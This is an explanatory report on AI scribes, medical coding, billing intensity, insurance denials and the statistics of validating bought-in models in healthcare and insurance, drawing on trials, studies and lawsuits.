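### What doctors gain

The case for AI scribes is that they save doctors time and reduce exhaustion. American doctors spend hours a day on notes, often in the evening, and many say a scribe lets them look at the patient instead of the screen. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of six health systems, found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so part of the fall could reflect enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter month.

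Randomised trials deal with the second problem but not the first, because doctors know whether they have a scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 238 doctors from 14 specialties received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. The table gives the change relative to doctors without a scribe.

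| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (may be chance) | −9.5% |
| Working conditions and burnout, scale 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| Task load, scale 0 to 400 | −40 | −32 (may be chance) |
| Work exhaustion, scale 0 to 4 | −0.32 | −0.23 (may be chance) |

Doctors with DAX Copilot felt better but saved no measurable time, so time savings can't be the whole explanation. Having less to remember during the visit may help, as may expecting to feel better. Doctors used either scribe in only about a third of their visits, which would dilute any effect.

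A second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, ran for 24 weeks with 66 practitioners. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, state that the software company gave no funding. Rethinking Clinical Trials describes the design as a stepped wedge, in which practitioners start using the tool at different, randomly chosen times and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, that exhaustion fell and that note quality did not suffer. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but that could have been chance.

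*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a larger, non-randomised study, compared 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American university health systems. Those with a scribe spent about 10% less time on documentation, or 16 fewer minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patients. If a visit lasts 20 minutes, that is 40 seconds a visit. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes. Work outside scheduled hours, which critics of medical record systems complain about most, did not change significantly. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those keen to use one may have differed from the rest.

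Pooling more studies adds little certainty. *Beyond Time Saved*, an overview from October 2026, cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate fall in documentation workload across 14 studies, most of low quality. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found that the effect on documentation time could be anything from a large saving to an increase. So the evidence that doctors feel less burdened is stronger than the evidence that they save much time.

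Neither trial was designed to show whether patients were harmed. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors used a scribe in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event. They also said they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. But a two-month trial would miss most of the harm that a wrong note can cause. If a scribe omits an allergy, the patient may not be given the drug they are allergic to until months later, by a doctor outside the trial.

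### Do doctors read the drafts?

Critics worry that busy doctors will sign drafts without reading them. At Davis, doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 drafts for which the supplier could provide editing data. They may have read those drafts and found nothing to fix, since about two thirds of the rated drafts had no faults. But one doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%, a gap that is hard to explain by the quality of the drafts alone.

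If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts had a potentially serious error, that would be about 400. If doctors left 14.9% of those unedited, as they did with drafts in general, about 60 would have gone into patients' records with the error intact. The real number should be lower, because doctors are more likely to edit a bad draft than a good one. Anderson told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that nobody had yet studied the edited notes that enter the record, so this rough estimate can't be checked against evidence.

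Even careful doctors have trouble spotting omissions, because they have to remember the visit to notice what is missing. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an interview study from November 2026, quotes a doctor who wondered when to make the corrections: "Now I have to remember which things I mentioned that it didn't include". Doctors who leave their notes until the evening may have seen 20 more patients by then.

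One partial remedy is to give the software more information. Doctors can say their examination findings aloud, as Kuhn recommends. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also used video of simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. In one of the other errors, it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

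### Accents, interpreters and other languages

How well a scribe works may depend on the patient and the recording conditions. Kuhn cites a study of home visits in which speech recognition made more errors for Black patients than for White patients, though the study did not test complete scribes. In the Veterans Health test, the scribes fell furthest behind humans when there was background noise or a clinician wore a mask. Two of the test's five cases featured foreign accents, too few to measure the effect of accents.

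AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into the clinical note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in English and Spanish that contained 20 planted interpreting mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's. This is probably because the scribes relied on the English half of the conversation, where the clinician's words were correct but the patient's had already passed through the interpreter. A scribe that also understood the Spanish could compare the two and warn the doctor of any mismatch.

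Hospitals that treat patients in languages other than English have little research to rely on. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, 87% of which used only English text.

### Summaries of long records

An AI scribe summarises a conversation of perhaps 15 minutes that the doctor has just had. A model that drafts a discharge letter may have to summarise hundreds of pages written by dozens of people, for a family doctor who saw none of it. Omissions are therefore easier to make in a discharge letter and harder to detect.

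Suppose a hospital stops a patient's blood thinner because of a bleeding ulcer and plans to restart it after two weeks. The decision to stop is in the drug chart, and the plan to restart is in one line of a specialist's note. If a model drafting the discharge letter leaves out that line, the letter will still correctly list the patient's medicines on the day she went home. Her family doctor has no reason to look for a missing plan, and she could have a stroke that the drug would have prevented.

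In work by Van Veen and colleagues, also cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, model summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as medical experts' in 45% of comparisons and better in 36%. The results were less favourable in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study of the summaries that emergency doctors pass to hospital wards. Doctors scored the model's summaries 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and the physicians' 4.50. The averages for completeness were closer, at 4.00 and 4.16, but the few bad summaries matter more to a hospital, and 12 of the 150 ratings of the model's summaries were as low as 2, compared with 3 of 150 for the physicians'.

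Shorter summaries can look more accurate than they are. In 2024 the health AI company Mendel checked 50 summaries of patient records by GPT-4o and 50 by Llama 3. It found 444 inconsistencies in GPT-4o's summaries and 325 in Llama 3's, which were shorter and less comprehensive (MedCity News, 2024). A model that writes less has fewer chances to make false statements, so a hospital that measures only hallucinations may choose the model that leaves out the most.

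These models are old, and current ones can process much longer records at once, which should reduce omissions. But the safety evidence lags behind the products. Of the 30 studies in the review, only one analysed the risks to patients, and only two tested their systems on data from outside the institution that built them.

### How one error spreads

One of the Davis drafts wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the doctor had signed it, diabetes could have been added to the patient's list of conditions, and the software preparing the next visit's note could have copied it from there. A summary written a year later would then draw on several notes that mentioned diabetes, which would look to a reader like independent confirmation even though they all repeated the same mistake.

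Models are not good at catching false clinical information. Digital Health Insights describes a test in which researchers gave their own scribe impossible laboratory values, such as negative potassium levels, and it kept them in 60% of cases. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites work in which language models elaborated on made-up clinical details in up to 82% of cases.

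The error can also reach models that learn from the record. An event model such as Epic's would treat the false diabetes entry as something that happened to the patient. One wrong entry among millions hardly changes the model's weights, but it can change that patient's risk score every time the model reads her history. Errors that many scribes make in the same way are a bigger danger for training, because they would look like a medical pattern. Speech recognition has a similar risk. Developers trained Distil-Whisper and other models on transcripts that Whisper had produced, and those models can inherit its mistakes.

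Nobody seems to have measured how many scribe errors later notes repeat. Doctors copied mistakes from old notes long before scribes existed, so a fair study would have to compare how often this happens with and without scribes. A hospital can make the software show where each diagnosis came from, so that a doctor can see whether it is based on a laboratory result or only on a sentence in an old draft.

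Keeping the recording would make corrections even easier, but recordings contain far more private information than notes do, and Kuhn warns that they may become evidence in a lawsuit. A hospital could keep them until the patient has had a few weeks to read the signed note online, because patients are well placed to notice if it lists an illness they have never had.

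## What happens when models handle medical bills and insurance claims?

A mistake in a clinical note can cause a billing error. To get paid, American hospitals and doctors send insurers claims that use codes to describe each patient's illness and treatment, and those codes come from the note.

### From the note to the payment

Suppose the doctor signs the AI scribe's draft without noticing that it records the 61-year-old man's father's diabetes as his own. A coder, who may be a person working with software, reads the note and chooses two kinds of code. The more than 70,000 ICD-10-CM codes describe diagnoses, and the about 10,000 CPT codes describe what the doctor did. The man gets R53.83 for tiredness and, wrongly, E11.9 for type 2 diabetes.

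The visit also has a code, which depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. For a returning patient, 99213 is a fairly simple visit and 99214 a more complex one. If the note makes the father's diabetes look like a condition the doctor also dealt with in the patient, the visit may qualify for 99214. If the insurer pays $90 for the first code and $130 for the second, the error adds $40 to the bill.

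The insurer's software then checks that the plan covers the patient and the service, and that the codes are consistent with each other. The insurer pays the claim, asks for the records or denies payment. The doctor or the patient can appeal a denial, first to the insurer and then often to an independent reviewer. For some expensive treatments, the insurer also requires prior authorisation, meaning the doctor must get its approval beforehand.

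| Step | Who is responsible | What a model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Doctor and insurer | Draft the request, or compare it with the insurer's criteria |
| Note | Doctor | Draft it from the conversation |
| Codes | Hospital or practice | Suggest codes and search the record for diagnoses that nobody coded |
| Claim check | Insurer | Sort claims, summarise records and flag doubtful codes |
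| Appeal | Patient, doctor and insurer | Explain the denial, draft the appeal or summarise it for a reviewer |

### How well do models assign codes?

Early language models were bad at medical coding. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave models the official description of a billing code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, but gave the exact code for only 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of 3,673 CPT codes. Some wrong answers were codes that were too vague to bill or did not exist. For nearly all the models, the most common wrong CPT code was 84120, a urine test, and the team found no pattern that explained the repeated codes.

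The test mostly measured memory and gave rare codes the same weight as common ones. In a sample weighted towards the codes the hospital used most, about 80% of GPT-4's answers had the right meaning.

Models do much better at assigning diagnosis codes when they can look them up. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers, who tested nine models on 500 emergency visits. Each model first described the diagnosis in words. The software then found ten similar descriptions among more than a million hospital records, and the model chose one. Judges who didn't know where the codes came from often rated the models' choices above the physicians'. But the test covered only the main diagnosis of patients who went home the same day, and a hospital stay can need a dozen codes or more.

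*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems for assigning ICD codes to discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. The first is an older classifier trained on that hospital's past codes. The second, CodeSeeker, takes a language model through a fixed series of steps. The third is an agent that can search the official code books freely. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model.

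| System | Rare codes | Common codes | Common injury and accident codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifier | 23 | 66 | 44 |
| CodeSeeker | 56 | 61 | 1 |
| Agent with the code books | 35 | 58 | 28 |
| The same model without the books | 18 | 50 | 5 |

Injuries are hard to code because one accident needs several codes. A hip broken by falling out of bed in a nursing home needs one code for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place. The agents usually missed such codes because they never searched for them. When they submitted a wrong code, they had nearly always read its entry in the code book first, so the remaining problem was judging which codes applied. Newer models may do better.

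Models seem to do even worse on procedure codes. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a study from UnitedHealth's technology company Optum, reported F1 scores of about 41 for diagnoses and 15 for procedures with GPT-5. Some of the shortfall comes from the test, because the answer key was the hospital's actual billing, which can include facts missing from the discharge summary. The study's own software attributed about a quarter of a sample of mismatches to this.

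People also disagree about which diagnosis codes are right. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, compared the codes that two teams assigned to the same 110 notes. The teams agreed on 73% of codes, and on 77% after independent coders removed those they considered indefensible. A model that disagrees with one team's answer may therefore be right.

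Results also depend on the mix of cases. A coding tool in South Australia's public hospitals scored 71 overall but 58 on complex acute cases once its developers excluded routine dialysis, according to *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, repeats one developer's figure of more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital system. To interpret that figure, a buyer would need to know which cases it covers and who decided the right answers.

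In practice the models mostly assist human coders. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified coders at a hospital in Taiwan. All three AI tools made coding faster across 10,688 discharge summaries, and the team reports that accuracy held up. One tool saved time despite scoring 22 on the trial's records, so faster coding is poor evidence that the suggestions were good. The best model, fine-tuned on the hospital's own summaries, scored 78 at that hospital and 64 at a second one where staff write notes differently.

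### When a nearly right code becomes a false claim

In a 2025 test on real clinical notes, a fine-tuned model chose the exact medical code 69% of the time and the right category 87% of the time, according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*. About 18 in every 100 codes were therefore in the right category but still wrong.

Small differences between diagnosis codes can change whether an insurer pays a medical bill, and how much. S72.001A means a broken right hip and S72.002A a broken left one, so an insurer may refuse to pay for an operation on the right hip if the bill has the code for the left. For a hospital stay, many insurers pay one sum that depends on the main diagnosis and on whether there were complications. After bowel surgery, "anaemia, unspecified" (D64.9) usually adds nothing, but "acute blood-loss anaemia" (D62) counts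 as a complication. If the insurer pays $12,000 for a stay without complications and $18,000 for one with them, using D62 instead of D64.9 can add $6,000 to the payment.

Under the US False Claims Act, a provider that knowingly overbills a government programme such as Medicare, the public insurance for older people, can owe three times the loss plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim. An honest mistake is not fraud, but "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A hospital that keeps billing from its coding tool after an audit shows that the tool adds unsupported diagnoses is in a much worse position than one that made the same errors without knowing. Medicare also requires providers to return overpayments that they discover.

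One safeguard is to require the software to support each billing code with evidence. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) proposes combining fixed billing rules with word-for-word quotations from the record, and having the system abstain when the evidence is insufficient. That would stop a model from inventing a diagnosis, but not from billing for the father's diabetes, because the signed note contains the words "History of diabetes". To catch that error, someone would have to compare the note with the recording or ask the patient.

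### Does AI documentation make bills bigger?

Insurers complain more about defensible but more expensive codes than about wrong ones. They say "coding intensity" is rising, meaning that claims increasingly describe sicker patients or more complex visits. Axios reported in April 2026 that insurers and providers in a working group run by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit research body, agreed that intensity had gone up. They disagree about why, and about whether it is a problem.

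AI scribes bring in moderate sums per doctor. A University of California, San Francisco study of 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians found that those who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more units of work, with no rise in denied claims. Advisory Board (2026) puts the gain at roughly $3,000 per doctor a year, some of which may come from seeing more patients. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports a larger figure from a Peterson study, in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider a month. At the $40 difference between billing codes 99213 and 99214, a doctor would earn about that much by billing 25 visits a month one level higher, or little more than one each working day.

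Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, a study of six hospital systems, found larger shifts. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for returning patients, HLTH (2026) reports. AI scribes can't explain all of that increase, because few doctors had one before 2023 and new national rules in 2021 changed how doctors choose the level of a visit. Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, accepts that better documentation may be part of the cause, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*.

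The insurers' most detailed case concerns hospital stays. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, estimated that a sharp rise in patients documented as complex had added $942 million to its members' costs from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, which software can find from a single laboratory value. The association found no matching change in treatment.

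An earlier analysis by its data company attributed 1.8 percentage points of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member, or about a fifth, to coding intensity. It also found that the growth in complex cases was concentrated in 10% of hospitals, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. Sicker patients would presumably turn up at most hospitals, so a change in some hospitals' billing fits this pattern better than patients getting sicker, though the pattern doesn't show whether the new bills are wrong.

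Hospitals answer that the old bills were too low. A doctor who manages three problems in a visit but records only one gets paid for one, so an AI scribe that records all three corrects the bill. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusations against AI unsubstantiated and lists other causes of rising intensity. The association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses, and its advisory commission linked insurers' own upcoding to $40 billion in overpayments in 2025. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that companies that make billing tools blame the payment system instead of AI. These companies profit from the tools, but they have a point, because the payment rules reward longer lists of diagnoses whether a person or an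 AI compiles them.

The flat treatment figures are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose doctors treat 40 of every 100 bowel-surgery patients for anaemia, but hospitals used to code it for only 25. If AI raises that to 40, the hospitals are billing for treatment they were already giving. If it raises it to 60, at least 20 patients have a diagnosis that led to no treatment. Billing rises and treatment stays the same in both cases, so insurers can't distinguish them from the totals. A more useful figure is the share of newly coded patients whose anaemia affected their care, which can include extra tests or monitoring as well as treatment, because the official rules allow a secondary diagnosis only if it did.

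The best evidence for office visits would come from independent coders listening to recordings of a sample of visits, without knowing which had used a scribe, and deciding which codes the doctor's work justified. Comparing their codes with the billed ones, before and after the scribe arrived, would show whether bills had become more accurate or had begun to overstate the work. A trial that assigned scribes at random would also show how much of the rise they caused. UCSF's finding about denials can't replace this evidence, because an insurer that sees only a plausible code has little reason to deny it.

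In Amazon's coding study, Shing and colleagues added short descriptions of coding styles, ranging from conservative to aggressive, to the model's prompt. One item specified whether to choose the lowest defensible visit level or the highest supportable one. The model followed the styles closely enough that an extremely aggressive one lowered its diagnosis score by 10 to 21 points on every set of notes. A hospital or its supplier can therefore change thousands of bills by editing a paragraph of instructions, so auditors should also ask to see those instructions.

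Even if every new code were correct, insurers would still pay more, because they negotiated their prices when doctors recorded less. Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board that insurers can accept the cost, downgrade expensive visits or lower their rates. Some have begun cutting payments. Downgrading every high-level visit reduces payment for accurate claims as well as inflated ones, and the American Hospital Association complains that providers must go through burdensome appeals to recover the money.

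### Prior authorisation, denials and the law

An insurer can use a language model to read a request for treatment, list which of the insurer's criteria the records meet, and point out missing documents. The model can also sort claims, sending simple ones straight to payment and unusual ones to staff. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, so it makes more sense to automate approvals than denials. Insurers seem to have published very little about how often these systems are wrong.

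The best-known lawsuit over AI denials concerns nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital and is not a language model. The families of two deceased members of UnitedHealth's Medicare plans sued the company in November 2023, claiming that it let the forecast replace doctors' judgement and ended care too early (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

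InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the health news site STAT that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the forecast, or about four hours for a 17-day stay. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have no room to accommodate someone who recovers slowly. A target for the average over many patients would leave some room, but staff would still be under pressure to keep stays close to the forecast.

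The court dismissed several claims in February 2025 but let those about breach of contract and good faith continue. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues, but the order did not decide whether the families' claims are valid.

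A forecast based on what happened to similar people can be accurate on average and still wrong for one patient. A language model that reads the patient's own file can avoid that error, but it may overlook the one page that justifies the treatment. With either tool, the reviewer has to look at the file as well as the software's answer.

American law increasingly requires a person to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

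| Where | Who must decide |
|---|---|
| Private Medicare plans, nationwide | A physician or other suitable health professional must review the denial, and an algorithm can't replace consideration of the individual patient |
| California, since January 2025 | Only a licensed physician or qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care, and AI may not rely solely on data about groups |
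| Texas, since September 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, even partly |
| Arizona, since July 2026 | A medical director must review each such denial individually |

State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and those plans cover most Americans with insurance through a job. The laws also set no minimum time for the reviewer to spend on each file. Someone who handles 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which may be too little to do more than agree with the software.

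In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right not to face a purely automated decision with serious effects. There are exceptions, but people can usually still get a human review. This covers refused motor and property claims as well as medical ones. Good accuracy figures for those claims are hard to find because insurers keep the letters, photographs and settlements private. The amount finally paid is also an imperfect measure of the correct amount, since it may reflect negotiation. The home insurer with the burst-pipe letter would have to test a model on its own past claims, and count wrongly refused claims separately from overpaid ones.

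### Patients who check their own bills

Patients now use the same general-purpose models to challenge hospitals and insurers. OpenAI counted nearly 2 million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, according to HFMA, an American association for healthcare finance staff. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot to understand bills, look for overcharges and appeal denials.

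A chatbot is well suited to the first of these jobs. The man with the false diabetes diagnosis would probably not recognise "E11.9" on a claim, but he would recognise "type 2 diabetes" and know that he doesn't have it. He would need his claim details and the visit note, because a bill alone may not show the diagnosis. Without the note, a chatbot can tell him what a code means but not whether the doctor did the work.

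Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, offers a free assistant that helps patients appeal denied claims. It analyses the denial letter, searches the patient's policy and outside medical research, and drafts an appeal, according to Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI*. This is another use of retrieval, and it should work better than asking a chatbot to argue from memory, which is what most patients do. Experts who reviewed some of those chatbot conversations for The New York Times found that the advice was sometimes wrong about the law or about how insurers work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients use chatbots to fight medical bills*.

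The successes so far are anecdotes. DistilINFO reports that Walter Kerr used Claude to help his partner, Jackie Davalos, contest a demand for $22,604 after an emergency visit. He called Claude "a useful adviser, but not a perfect one". He then helped other patients, some of whom gave up or were still waiting for a reply.

Insurers selling plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied 19% of in-network claims in 2024, or about 85 million, and individual insurers' rates ranged from 3% to 36%, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Claim Denial Appeal Letter Generator* (2026). Few patients appeal, so a tool that made appealing easier could help many people even if its letters were no better than what patients write themselves. Nobody seems to have measured whether such a tool helps. A fair test would offer it to a random half of patients with a denied claim, then compare how many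 in each half appealed and how much they recovered.

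## How can a firm test and supervise a model it did not build?

An insurer that pays to use another company's model is responsible for every letter the model drafts, but it has never seen the model's weights or training text. If a reply about a burst pipe promises cover that the policy excludes, the policyholder will complain to the insurer. Banks and hospitals are in the same position.

A firm can test its use of the model instead of the model itself. An insurer, for example, can measure how often the model gets the excess wrong in the insurer's letters without knowing how the model learned English. American bank regulators take a similar view of bought-in models in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, although they wrote it for other kinds of model. They note that a vendor may withhold its code, data and method, but say the bank should still check that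 the product is accurate and suits its purpose.

A firm can compare a language model's output with the truth just as well as it can with a simpler model. Judging the design is harder, because a validator can question the 30 inputs of a credit-scoring formula one by one, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. Testing a model for one use doesn't show that it works for another, so a model that passes on claim letters still has to pass a separate test on medical reports.

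### From a task to an approval

An insurer that wants a model to draft replies to home-insurance letters starts by writing down that task and which mistakes would do the most harm. Stating the wrong excess costs money. Overlooking a customer's disabled father could leave the family without a kitchen he can use. A stiff sentence does almost no harm. The insurer sets a separate limit for each kind of mistake, say 1 letter in 1,000 for a wrong statement about cover or the excess, and 1 in 200 for a missed vulnerability. It should do this before it sees any results, because people who have already seen a model's score tend to find it acceptable.

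The insurer then draws a random sample of recent letters, including blurred scans and rambling ones, and experienced staff record the facts a correct reply must contain. The insurer's archive has an advantage over public benchmarks because the model's supplier has almost certainly never trained on it. Staff use one part of the sample to improve the prompt and reserve the rest for the final test. They can also collect unusually difficult letters to find where the model fails, but these belong in a separate set because mixing them in would distort the error rate.

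People who did not build the application should run the final test. The regulators call this "effective challenge" and want the challengers to have expertise, independence and enough influence to get changes made. A validator who reports to the project's manager may have only the expertise. A supplier's own test can't replace this one, though most UK financial firms rely on suppliers' assurances.

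The insurer then does a parallel run, in which staff answer the letters as usual while the model drafts replies that nobody sends. Suppose that among 2,000 letters, there are 40 where only the staff make a mistake and 24 where only the model does. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 16, so the model is probably better, but the insurer can't be sure. Someone also has to check a sample of the letters on which staff and model agree, because both may have used the same outdated policy document.

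The approval should name the type of letter, the version of the model and the check a handler must make. The insurer might leave out letters about injuries and disputes until it has tested the model on them. If it must start before the tests finish, it would be sensible to follow the regulators' advice for other models, which is to tell users about the model's limitations, restrict its use and watch it more closely.

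Monitoring then picks up changes, but it can take weeks. Suppose 1% of drafts normally contain an error, and staff recheck 200 a week. They will find about two errors a week, and an alarm set at six will go off falsely about once in 60 weeks. If the error rate doubles, the alarm will go off in only about one week in five, so the insurer could easily take a month to notice. If the rate jumps to 5%, the insurer will usually know within a week. Complaints and the amount of editing that handlers do take less work to track, but both can stay flat while handlers become careless.

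The insurer should rerun its locked test set whenever the model version or the prompt changes, because a change that looks sensible can make the output worse, as the Tortus study of clinical notes found. Rerunning 3,000 letters on a middle-priced model costs less than $30. Almost every draft will be worded differently, so software should extract the excess, the cover decision and the promised dates from the old and new drafts, and staff can then read only the letters where those details differ.

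### How many documents are enough?

Suppose the insurer tests 300 letters and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the model gets a share *p* of letters wrong, the chance of finding none in *n* letters is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The largest *p* that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is the upper end of what the test can support. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving gives

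*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an insurer checks 300 letters and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the sample size, at 95% confidence. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs 3,000 letters without an error. At three minutes each and $40 an hour, checking them costs $6,000.

One mistake doesn't ruin the test, but it makes the test longer.

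| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Documents needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 10,500 |

A good model can fail a test of this size by chance. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 letters without an error. A firm with the resources should plan a larger test that allows for a few errors.

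The arithmetic also assumes that the sample resembles future letters and that the checkers notice every error. If they notice half, the limit doubles. The limit is much higher for small groups. If 1% of the insurer's letters are in Polish, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the error rate for Polish letters is probably below 10%.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general's office settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for at least four large hospitals in the state. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the office alleged was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. The five-year settlement requires the company to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure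 it advertises, or have an independent auditor support the figure. It must also warn customers about known harmful uses of its products.

By the rule of three, a firm would need to find no errors in 300,000 summarized documents to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. Checking them by hand at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or seven to eight years of one person's work. The firm could have software flag suspicious summaries and check only those by hand, but it would then not count any errors the software missed.

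The unit of an error rate matters just as much. If Pieces' figure had been per sentence, and summaries had 20 sentences each, about 1 summary in 5,000 would contain a severe error. A hospital should ask any supplier what it counted, who checked, how many documents they checked and what made an error "severe".

### What review leaves behind

Firms usually rely on staff to catch the mistakes that remain. If a share *e* of drafts contains a serious error and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, the share that gets through is

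*e* × (1 − *d*)

The table applies this to a hospital group that produces a million notes a year.

| Drafts with a serious error | Reviewers catch a third | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (50,000 notes) | 33,000 remain | 25,000 remain | 5,000 remain |
| 1% (10,000 notes) | 6,700 remain | 5,000 remain | 1,000 remain |
| 0.1% (1,000 notes) | 670 remain | 500 remain | 100 remain |

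The rate in the top row is close to the one doctors at Davis reported for their AI scribe in 2024. Even with excellent reviewers, 5,000 seriously wrong notes a year would go into patients' records.

Studies suggest that human reviewers miss many AI errors. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 family doctors answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced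 were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

Both experiments were small, and people may be more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long day. The radiologists did look at the images and the wrong rating still swayed them, which suggests that the problem goes beyond skipping the review.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a note is a different task, but the same effect could cancel much of the benefit of a better model. For example, if a new model halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 60%, the rate of missed errors stays at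 0.4%.

A firm can measure *d* directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find, as long as it removes every planted error before a draft leaves the firm. If reviewers find 140 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, give or take about six points. The planted errors should include omissions, which are the hardest to spot.

A firm can also estimate the number of errors without planting any, by having two people review the same drafts independently. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%, so the 30 errors on the second list are probably about 60% of the total. The total is then about 50, of which the pair found 46. The estimate is too low if both people tend to overlook the same errors.

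### Can one model mark another's work?

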